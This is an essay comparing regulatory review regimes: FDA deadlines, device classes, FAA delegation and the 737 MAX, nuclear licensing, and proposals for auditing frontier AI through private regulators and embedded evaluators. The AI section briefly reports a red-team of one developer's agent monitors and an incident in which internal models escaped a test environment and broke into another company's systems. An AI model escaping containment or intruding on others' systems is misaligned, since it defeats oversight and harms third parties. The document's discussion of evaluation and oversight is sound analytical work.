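Either the money or the deadlines could have produced this result. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Each additional employee was associated with an approval rate about 0.1 per cent higher in any given month. Compounded over 1,000 more employees, that would be an increase of at least 60 per cent. Staffing therefore seems to matter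 a great deal, although this estimate assumes that the thousandth new employee helps as much as the first.

*Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used drug sales to value the earlier access that came from the faster reviews. It estimated that the law was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to producers and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers, a total gain equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life.

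The figure of 56,000 rests on the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the law caused every drug withdrawal and that none of the withdrawn drugs helped anyone. But it leaves out drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings, so the total harm from faster review could be higher. The total would have to be two and a half times that figure to cancel even the lowest estimate of the gain. The gain is also less certain than it looks, because Philipson and colleagues inferred it from drug spending and did not measure improvements in health.

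### Approvals just before a deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA approved many drugs shortly before its review deadlines, and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. These drugs included the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, which their makers withdrew in 2004 and 2005. Carpenter, a political scientist, later questioned whether drug-style approval would suit AI.

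The FDA disputed the results. Its own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, said the FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse one if it had doubts about safety. Carpenter and his co-authors rechecked their data and stood by the findings.

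The 2012 study covered a longer period and gives strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA acted. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month the rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. There was no such peak before 1992. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in the twelfth month under the 12-month deadline and in the tenth month after Congress shortened it, a shift that would be hard to explain if the deadline had not caused it.

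Carpenter and colleagues then studied 337 drugs submitted after the law took effect, comparing those the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines with those it approved at other times. They adjusted for each drug's novelty, the disease it treated and the company's experience.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, compared with others |
|---|---|
| New warning of the most serious kind on the label | 3.3 times as high |
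| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 times as high |
| Withdrawal of some dosage forms, for any reason | 1.5 times as high, but not statistically significant |

The figure for safety withdrawals is the least reliable of these because withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change it a lot. The warnings are more common and show the same pattern.

The deadline might not be to blame if riskier drugs take longer to review and so are approved closer to it. In a supplementary analysis that partly addresses this problem, Carpenter and colleagues compared the rushed drugs with similar ones that the FDA had approved at the same point in a review before it had deadlines. The rushed drugs still did worse. The researchers suspect that the FDA runs out of time for the last steps, such as writing the label and planning how to manage known risks. Even a drug worth approving can do harm if its label does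 not tell doctors who should avoid it.

The FDA can refuse a drug, as Woodcock pointed out, but refusal is a drastic step when reviewers think the drug is probably safe and just want another month to check. It sends the application back to the company and can keep patients waiting much longer than a month, so an official in that position has a strong reason to approve.

These findings are consistent with those of Philipson and colleagues. Patients can gain a lot from earlier access to most drugs while a few rushed decisions hurt some of them, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. If so, the FDA might have kept much of the benefit by hiring the same reviewers and letting them finish a few applications late. In 2008 it began to follow the deadlines less strictly.

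### The first device of its kind

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers of the simplest, Class I, usually just register their factories. For Class II, a company generally has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Class III devices carry the highest risk and usually need clinical evidence and full approval. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the average cost of meeting FDA requirements was $24 million for a Class II device and $75 million for a Class III device.

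Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first device of a new kind spent 34 per cent longer in review than the ones that followed it. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies reviews of about 28 months for the first device and 21 months for later ones. But earlier studies of drugs had found that pioneers were approved faster.

Stern found little relationship between a device's technical novelty and how long it waited for approval, which suggests that the delay wasn't mainly due to reviewers needing time to understand new technology. Waits became much shorter once the FDA published guidelines for a type of device. The first company had to work out with the FDA which trials to run and what to put in the application, and its competitors could then follow the same approach. A regulator can shorten this delay by writing the guidelines earlier, without asking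 for less evidence.

The wait costs the pioneer about $6.7 million on top of the $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market, according to Fierce Biotech's *Study*. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, from the Smith School of Business, reports that the wait also uses up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself. That suggests a head start of only about three or four years. Everyone benefits from the guidelines, but the first applicant pays for most of the delay in producing them, so a company may prefer to let a rival go first.

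Small companies seem less likely than large ones to be first with a new kind of device. Private companies with less than $500 million in revenue made 14 per cent of the follow-on devices but only 7 per cent of the first ones. The FDA's slower review of first devices may be part of the reason, since small companies find it harder to borrow while they wait. They may also avoid new kinds of device because the trials are expensive and the market is uncertain, problems that would remain even if the FDA reviewed every device equally fast.

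### What happens when requirements fall

The FDA sometimes moves an established type of device to a lower class. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used these moves to measure what the stricter rules had been preventing. He compared each reclassified type with similar types that kept their class, and checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

Moving a device type from Class III to Class II at least doubled the number of patents and of new devices that companies submitted. The number of companies submitting to the FDA for the first time rose by 600 per cent, but from a low base, going from about one per device type every ten years to about seven. A count of refusals would have missed these companies because they had not applied before. They do not seem to have been drawn away from similar devices, where Rogers found no change.

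Submissions jumped as soon as the rules changed, while patents rose slowly. Some companies probably had products ready, including some already on sale in Europe, that had not been worth the cost of a full approval. Others began new research only when they could expect an easier review.

Safety did not clearly worsen. Serious injuries and deaths rose after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but the increase was not statistically significant. According to ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), an earlier version of the research found more hospitalisations after these moves, but not more deaths or life-threatening events. Serious events fell after devices moved from Class II to Class I.

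Rogers thinks lawsuits explain the improvement. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the maker of a Class II device some protection in court, and the company lost that protection when the device moved to Class I. Larger companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, accounted for most of the improvement, as Shavell's account of liability predicts.

The FDA chose these devices because they had good safety records, and all were established types. Only 12 of the moves in the study were from Class III to II. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the FDA lowered its requirements for a risky new type of device. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, give a reason for caution about doing so. They compared the United States with Europe, which required less testing, and estimated that the American requirements were close to the best balance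 between learning about a device and getting it to patients quickly. They thought Europe would have gained from more testing.

Grennan and Town also expected benefits from monitoring devices more closely after they go on sale. An agency that shifts work from before a sale to after it cannot simply cut its reviewers, because monitoring needs staff too. The GAO found that the FDA lacks the staff and legal powers to handle device recalls well, according to Citeline.

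### Four kinds of review clock

A review clock limits how long a regulator can take to decide, but it doesn't give the agency more reviewer time. An agency with 40 reviewers, each working 50 weeks a year, can spend 20 weeks of reviewer time on each of 100 applications. If it receives 160 applications, it can spend only 12.5 weeks on each, whatever the deadline. Application fees help because they bring in more money as applications increase, although the agency still has to find and train staff. Without more staff, it has to save time somewhere, and the kind of clock affects where.

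| Kind of clock | When time runs out | How an understaffed regulator may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The review continues, and the regulator may lose money or face criticism | Rush the applications that can still meet the target and neglect those that have missed it |
| Hard deadline | The regulator must approve or refuse | Refuse when unsure, or approve with less checking |
| Stopped clock | Time does not count while the company answers questions | Ask more questions |
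| Deemed approval | The applicant may go ahead | Let low-priority applications through unread, or call them incomplete |

The FDA's deadlines for drug reviews are targets, but they are unusually strong because missing them puts the agency's fees at risk. Once the FDA has missed a deadline, approving the drug a week later helps its record no more than approving it a year later. Under the 12-month deadline, the approval rate in the fourteenth month was about an eighth of the rate in the twelfth. A target that also measured how late each decision was would give officials a reason to keep working on overdue reviews.

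A hard deadline, like the 18-month limit President Trump set for the NRC, doesn't allow the regulator to finish late. This protects companies from open-ended reviews, but it can hurt a company whose application needs only a few more weeks.

Stopping the clock while a company answers questions seems fairer, because a regulator should not be blamed for slow replies. But it also lets officials who are falling behind gain time by sending another question. They can then report that they met every deadline, even though companies waited much longer than the counted time. Publishing the total time as well as the counted time makes this easier to notice.

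Under the 1938 law, a drug was deemed approved if the FDA did not act within 60 days, which the agency could extend to 180. Deemed approval puts the risk of a slow review on the public. From 1962, Congress allowed the FDA 180 days, but this was a weaker limit because a drug stayed off the market if the agency missed the deadline.

The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market under the older system. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, did not have enough evidence to show that the drug was dangerous, so she told the company that its application was incomplete. Each new version started another 60 days, and she kept sending the application back until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. Automatic approval was safe in this case only because a determined official could restart the clock. A regulator without that power would have to find a reason to object or let the product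 through. The NSA would be in that position under the proposed 30-day AI reviews if the law did not let it reject incomplete files.

A deadline's effect also depends on which steps it covers. In the European Union, government-approved private organisations certify medical devices. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* reports a current median wait of about 19 to 22 months, based on a survey of the industry. A substantial part of that time goes on steps before the technical review starts and on issuing the certificate after it ends, so a deadline for the review alone would not cover much of the delay. From 2028, each certifying organisation will have to publish its own median time from application to certificate.

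## Letting companies and outside bodies do the checking

An agency with too few reviewers can delegate reviews to companies or outside bodies. In Europe, approved private organisations review medical devices. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further by letting an aircraft maker's employees approve much of its work, an arrangement called delegated certification. This lets the FAA approve new aircraft with far fewer officials, but it failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. AI developers have begun to bring in outside evaluators, an arrangement that avoids some of the faults in Boeing's case but repeats others.

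### How the FAA delegates

Approval of a new aircraft design takes five steps.

1. The company applies, and the FAA sets the certification basis, the list of safety rules that the design must satisfy. It adds special conditions for features that the rules don't cover.
2. The company writes certification plans, which set out how it will show compliance with each rule by calculation, ground test or flight test.
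3. The FAA decides which approvals to keep and which to hand to a special unit inside the company. It is supposed to keep whatever is new or critical to safety.
4. The company's engineers run the tests. Members of the unit, who are also company employees, check the results and approve the delegated items in the FAA's name.
5. The FAA reviews the items it kept, sends its own pilots to fly the aircraft, and issues the certificate.

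Suppose the FAA had 40 specialists for a project with 90 certification plans, and each plan took one specialist two years to check. Checking all 90 would take four and a half years, while checking only 12 would take about seven months. The saving is smaller in practice, because officials have to supervise the unit and can do much of their checking while the company is still building and testing.

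About 1,500 Boeing employees belonged to the company unit that did certification work for the FAA, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the certification work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Delegated work is also hard to take back because engineers learn a new technology by working on it. After some years, the people who best understand the newest flight controls work for the company.

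### The 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a new version of the 737, a design from the 1960s. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

The FAA first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and the delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

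Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful that March. The software could now move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, it worked at low speeds, and a false reading from a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly. The FAA's test pilots knew about the change, but the inspector general found that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not.

Boeing had a financial reason to avoid drawing attention to MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this test and did not tell the agency, according to the final report of the House transportation committee.

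A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, software that automatically pushed the plane's nose down. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, after most other countries had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

The official inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. The House committee blamed Boeing for its technical assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. But an expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary found the certification system sound and wanted to keep delegation.

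The FAA also made a serious mistake unrelated to delegation. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends aviation's software standards as a model for AI because they require developers to document each stage of their work and let outsiders check it. Better documentation might not have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, however. The plane's MCAS flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong, partly because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. Checking that the code matched the specification would not have found the error.

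### The 2020 law and the 777X

Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each member of a company's unit, and it cannot delegate certain critical findings until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them. Companies must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and managers who pressure unit members face penalties.

Boeing's next large aircraft, the 777X, is years late. The table gives the main reasons for each change in its schedule.

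| Date of announcement | First delivery expected | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2020 | — |
| October 2019 | 2021 | Engine fault |
| July 2020 | 2022 | Weak demand in the pandemic |
| January 2021 | Late 2023 | Tougher certification, design changes, weak demand |
| April 2022 | 2025 | Certification |
| October 2024 | 2026 | Cracked engine mounts, a strike |
| October 2025 | 2027 | Certification |

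The new law cannot have caused the first two years of delay, which came before it passed, or the year that Boeing lost to engine mount problems and a strike. Certification can therefore account for at most four of the seven years, and weak demand contributed to the first of those four.

Technical problems also caused some of the certification delay. In May 2021 the FAA refused to let certification flights begin, partly because Boeing's data were incomplete and partly because a test aircraft had pitched without a command from its pilots. It did not allow the flights until July 2024. In September 2025 Boeing's chief executive said that certification was behind plan although the aircraft had no new technical problem, which is the clearest sign of a regulatory delay. Even then, it is hard to tell how much the new law contributed, because the FAA would probably have been more cautious after two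 crashes anyway.

Some of the extra time was useful. Boeing found the cracked engine mounts in August 2024. Under the schedule it announced in January 2021, the aircraft would already have been carrying passengers by then.

Congress did relax one part of the law, which had barred the FAA from certifying aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Boeing was going to miss that deadline with two versions of the MAX, one smaller and one larger. Congress lifted the bar in return for other safety improvements, which suggests that a penalty deters a company less when the company is too important for lawmakers to enforce it.

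### Private regulators and yearly audits for AI

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a government commission license private regulators, which would write safety standards for AI developers and audit the developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. Developers that joined could not be sued when someone else misused their models to cause harm, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

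The plan would delay releases very little, because a developer without a certificate could still release its model and would only lose the protection from lawsuits. Under Amodei's proposal for government-licensed testers, by contrast, the government could block a model that failed.

Private regulators would be more independent than Boeing's unit, but they would still need customers. If six developers were divided equally among three regulators, losing one client could halve a regulator's income. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient regulator, Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the protection from every developer it had certified. But if most of the industry used the same regulator, officials might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, much as Congress hesitated to stop the MAX.

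With the protection from lawsuits, a developer that was careless about misuse but not grossly negligent would pay nothing to the victims, so the public would depend more heavily on the private regulator. Ball suggests a weaker version in which protection ends above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million.

Illinois has a simpler requirement that, from 2028, large frontier developers hire an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with the state's safety law. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) note in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the law also makes developers publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Developers write much of this framework themselves, and a vague one is easier to follow, whereas Boeing's employees check against rules set by the FAA.

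Annual audits are also slow for this industry. New models replace old ones so quickly that an auditor could report on a model after most customers had moved to its successor. The audits would be more useful for checking practices that last from one model to the next, such as how a company investigates incidents.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators have tested AI models with the same kind of access that customers have, so they learn little about how a developer runs its models internally. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, this was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and it found several previously unknown weaknesses.

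A second assessment took place after OpenAI's internal models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Researchers from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

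In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI named four assessors in November. The table lists the main terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with about the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
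| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and staff | Two reports, with possible redactions and limits on using what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of a model from one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
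| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Will publish findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access at Anthropic comes close to the promise. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with a colleague. The company withholds model architecture from them because they may also work for rivals.

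OpenAI's assessors get much less access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

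### Which of Boeing's faults remain

In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the regulator, 39 per cent of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure. Outside evaluators do not depend on the developer for promotion, so they can more easily disagree with it, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

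CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out that the developers still choose their evaluators. No law requires them to invite a critic back. Money can also weaken independence. Anthropic wants evaluators that don't depend on it financially, but it will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed some. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company concedes pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is accepting computing, equipment and office space from OpenAI, but no other payment.

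Assessors with narrow assignments could miss problems, as happened with MCAS, which changed in a part of the project that the FAA was no longer watching closely. At OpenAI, METR will study misbehaviour in a single training run, so a fault in another run would be outside its assignment. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators whatever they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse.

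Limits on publishing what employees say in conversation are just as important. Suppose an OpenAI employee told Apollo about an alarming test like the one in Boeing's simulator. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, which would at least warn readers that something was missing.

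Anthropic's redactions create a different problem. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative in studying how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details would help other developers go faster, and that this study was separate from the new embedded evaluators. His reason for the redactions is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check them, and no regulator has the power to demand the missing evidence and act on it.

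Unlike Boeing's unit, which could approve parts of an aircraft on the government's behalf, the AI evaluators have no approval role, so they add no formal waiting time and cannot stop a release. If they find a danger and the developer ignores it, they can publish what the agreement allows or complain to senior managers. Transluce can also raise the matter with the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its full report. Charnock and colleagues want serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body when other safeguards fail.

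A future licensing agency might rely on these evaluators to save time, as the FAA relied on Boeing. It would then need enough specialists of its own to notice when an evaluator missed something. METR already works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it might overlook the same problem at both developers.

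## What longer review buys in safety

A longer review is justified only if it prevents enough harm. For nuclear reactors, this is hard to measure because severe accidents are rare, and because people also die from the pollution of coal burned while a reactor awaits approval. The best American evidence links longer reviews of operating licences to fewer minor incidents, but it can't show that the extra time made reactors safer or meltdowns less likely.

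### Longer reviews and fewer incidents

Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, studied the tougher regulation of the 1970s. The "triangle" was the close alliance of utilities, the AEC and the congressional committee that oversaw it, which broke up as activists, courts and state politicians became involved. From the NRC's document archive, Benson collected several measures of the burden on each reactor:

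- how long the construction permit and the operating licence each took, from acceptance of the application to approval
- how many documents state and county governments filed in the case
- how often the company amended its preliminary and final safety reports

Operating licences issued before the Calvert Cliffs ruling of July 1971 took an average of 21 months, while those that companies applied for after the ruling took 82 months.

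Reviews took longer where the state government was more involved. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of documents a state filed was associated with a review about 10 per cent longer for construction permits and 9 per cent longer for operating licences, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Among operating licence applications from 1975 onwards, the figure was 31 per cent. States that were more liberal filed many more documents in these later cases. State involvement may have caused the delays, but a longer review also gives a state more time to file documents.

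Benson built on a 1979 study by Cohen, who found that construction permits took about 11 months longer when opponents raised objections about preventing or containing accidents. Hearing boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 substantive objections. Cohen concluded that most of the delay came from the NRC staff's own doubts about safety, and warned that streamlining could be dangerous, though there was little data at the time to test this.

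Benson tested whether longer reviews improve safety, using the reports that operators must send the NRC when, for example, a safety system fails or a reactor shuts down unexpectedly. The NRC standardised the criteria for these reports in 1984, so the study covers 115 reactors from 1984 to 2020. An operating licence review that took 1 per cent longer was associated with about 0.4 per cent fewer reports. The number of reports therefore varies with review time to the power −0.4. Doubling the review time corresponds to 24 per cent fewer reports, and the increase from 21 to 82 months corresponds to 42 per cent fewer.

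None of the other measures predicted safety. Benson suspects that operating licence reviews mattered because they set procedures and limits for a particular plant, whereas construction permit reviews dealt with unfinished designs.

The lack of a link between state involvement and safety is weak evidence that state involvement wasted time. If a 9 per cent longer review reduces reports by the usual amount, the reduction is less than 4 per cent, which is too small for Benson's data to detect. The study therefore can't show whether a month spent answering a hostile state improves safety as much as a month spent answering a careful engineer.

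### What else could explain the result

Benson compared reactors at the same point in time and adjusted for their age, size and ownership, the experience of their designers and builders, state politics, and incidents at similar reactors. Other versions of the analysis gave reductions of 0.27 to 0.51 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra review.

The main difficulty is that review time doesn't measure how much work reviewers did. The NRC could not license a plant to operate until it was nearly finished, so a plant whose owner ran out of money also had a long "review". The owner of Watts Bar in Tennessee suspended construction after applying, and the plant's two reactors had some of the longest reviews. A late plant might also have been safer because it had newer equipment. Benson still found a reduction of 0.4 per cent after adjusting for construction time and cost, which makes this explanation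 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Other problems could hide a benefit. Careless builders may have received longer reviews and still had more incidents, which would make long reviews look less useful than they were. Some important rules, such as the new emergency cooling standards, applied to every reactor, including those already licensed, so comparing reactors would not show their effect.

The study also leaves out reactors that never got a licence. Benson found no case in which regulators formally rejected an application, because utilities withdrew first. Two utilities dropped plans for reactors at Bodega Bay in California and Ravenswood in New York City after AEC staff indicated that approval was unlikely. If review mostly improved safety by discouraging bad projects, a study of completed reactors would not show it.

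Benson looked for a natural experiment that would separate cause from coincidence but did not find one. The 0.4 per cent is plausibly an effect of careful review, but there is a real chance that much of it comes from something else.

Even if longer review caused all of the safety gain associated with it, later improvements mattered far more. In 2020, long after its licensing review had ended, the typical reactor filed 97 per cent fewer reports than it had in 1984.

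### From minor incidents to meltdowns

Benson acknowledges that the reported events are rarely serious. Suppose a meltdown requires three independent safety systems to fail at once, and a doubled review makes each of them 24 per cent less likely to fail. The risk of a meltdown then falls by 56 per cent, more than twice the fall in minor failures.

But safety systems are not always independent. The Browns Ferry fire, for example, damaged cables for several of them at once. A plant can report few small faults for years and still have this kind of weakness. The number of reported faults also depends on how honest operators are, so a plant that reports every fault looks worse than one that overlooks some.

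### Deaths when reactors close or never open

Nuclear plant closures after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan are the clearest evidence of what happens without nuclear power. Germany shut more than half of its nuclear capacity. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022) uses hourly power plant data and machine learning to estimate what would have happened if the plants had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of that cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. If deaths accounted for just over half of the cost and each was valued at €5 million, the closures killed roughly 300 to 800 people a year.

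*The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* uses hourly data for all 17 reactors closed since 2011 and finds that the closures caused avoidable carbon emissions.

After the Fukushima nuclear accident, higher electricity prices led people in Japan to use less heating in cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, estimates that the resulting deaths would probably exceed the accident's own toll within four years if the study's results held across the whole country. The paper puts that toll at 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, which was itself a safety measure, and a projected 130 from radiation. On that estimate, the higher prices would have killed at least 340 people a year.

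Both countries stopped using reactors that were already built, so they lost cheap electricity at once. These closures differ from licensing delays, because a utility that never builds a reactor can spend the money on something else.

The largest estimate comes from the economists Makarin and Qian and their co-author Wang, who calculate that the slowdown in reactor construction after the 1986 Chernobyl accident led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, the researchers extended the earlier trend in construction, found that the world had 389 fewer plants than the trend predicted, and estimated the loss using an index that links air pollution to life expectancy. The loss averages more than 800,000 years of life per missing plant.

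The American part of this estimate is hard to believe. US utilities placed their last reactor orders in 1978, but Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) repeats the claim that the 1986 Chernobyl accident ended reactor construction in the United States. Reactors that opened in the early 1980s came from a backlog of older orders, so extending that trend wrongly assumes that utilities were still ordering new ones.

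The loss per plant also looks too high. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which found that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands of extra deaths a year. That is fewer than 100 per reactor. If each death shortens a life by ten years, a plant running for 60 years would have to prevent about 1,300 deaths a year to save 800,000 years of life. A plant may have several reactors, but that explains only part of the gap.

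| Case | What the estimate compares | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|
| Germany after 2011 | Actual power generation with a model of generation without the closures | €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths |
| Japan after 2011 | Deaths with and without higher electricity prices | At least 340 deaths a year, if extended to the whole country |
| United States in 2005 | 104 working reactors with coal plants | Thousands of deaths a year |
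| Worldwide after 1986 | Actual construction with the earlier trend | 318 million years of life in total |

Delay can also keep older plants running. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, argues that construction delays in democracies kept less safe reactors in use longer. Benson's U.S. data offer little support for this, since there were no fewer reports from newer reactors than from older ones.

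### Weighing a year's delay

The National Research Council estimated that replacing 104 reactors would cause "thousands" of deaths a year, or about 10 to 95 per reactor. If a reactor opens a year late because its review took six years instead of five, and coal plants supply the electricity in the meantime, the delay would cause about 10 to 95 deaths. This gives a rough figure to compare with any lives saved by the longer review.

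Benson estimates that the longer review would reduce minor incidents by 7 per cent. Suppose it also reduces the risk of a severe accident by 7 per cent, from a starting level of 1 in 10,000 a year, over 40 years. For the review to save as many lives as were lost to the delay, a severe accident would have to kill between 36,000 and 340,000 people. Fukushima killed fewer than 2,000, including projected cancer deaths.

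On these assumptions, a year of review that keeps a finished reactor idle probably causes more deaths than it prevents. The delay is easier to justify if reactors are more dangerous than assumed, if a cleaner fuel replaces the missing power, or if the estimate also includes the value of land and homes abandoned after an accident. A longer review does almost no harm if it runs alongside construction and doesn't delay the opening.

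### Two kinds of error

A regulator can err by approving a dangerous design or blocking a useful one. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed designs are dangerous. In a quick review, the regulator approves four of the dangerous designs and blocks nine of the 90 safe ones. If it applies a stricter standard to the same evidence, it might approve only one dangerous design but block 30 safe ones. If it instead takes another year to run better tests, it might approve two dangerous designs and block only five safe ones, but the other 85 safe designs would arrive a year later.

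People usually blame regulators for dangerous approvals, because the victims of an accident know what harmed them. Nobody can say which Germans died because a coal plant replaced a reactor, so their families don't complain to the government. People also tend to worry more about radiation than about air pollution, according to Scientific American.

Some of this caution makes sense even for someone who wants more reactors, because approving one dangerous reactor can cause a country to block many safe ones later. Public approval of nuclear power fell sharply after Chernobyl and in many places never recovered (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Italy's 1987 referendum led it to phase out its existing plants and ban new ones.

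Regulators don't always lean towards caution. Patients who are waiting for a drug know who they are and can organise, and their complaints helped bring about the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved just before those deadlines had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Companies such as Boeing also have a strong interest in quick approval. Whether a regulator more often approves too quickly or too slowly depends partly on who can put pressure on it.

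### Scott Alexander's argument about an AI pause

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 post on the debate about pausing AI, describes several kinds of pause, including one that would last until governments had set up an agency like the FDA to examine frontier models. The blogger Scott Alexander draws on the record of American regulators to sum up the case for this pause, saying that regulation usually stops bad things and fails predictably, by stopping good things too.

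His main example is the NRC. Since it was created in 1975, he writes, the United States has had no major nuclear accident, but only because the NRC prevented any plants from being built until 2023. He describes drugs and San Francisco housing similarly. An AI regulator with this record would slow progress enormously or stop it, but the AI would be safe. That tradeoff might be worthwhile if AI could destroy the world, but not if the worst risk were more spam.

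Three Mile Island is a problem for the claim about accidents, because the NRC had licensed that reactor to operate only a year before the meltdown. Alexander can reply that the containment held and the accident was not a disaster for the public. But then much of the credit belongs to the containment building, and the review still failed to prevent a meltdown.

A record without disasters can't show whether regulators halved the risk of one. If 100 reactors ran for 45 years, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster every year, the chance of no disasters would be about 64 per cent. If the annual risk were twice as high, the chance would still be about 41 per cent.

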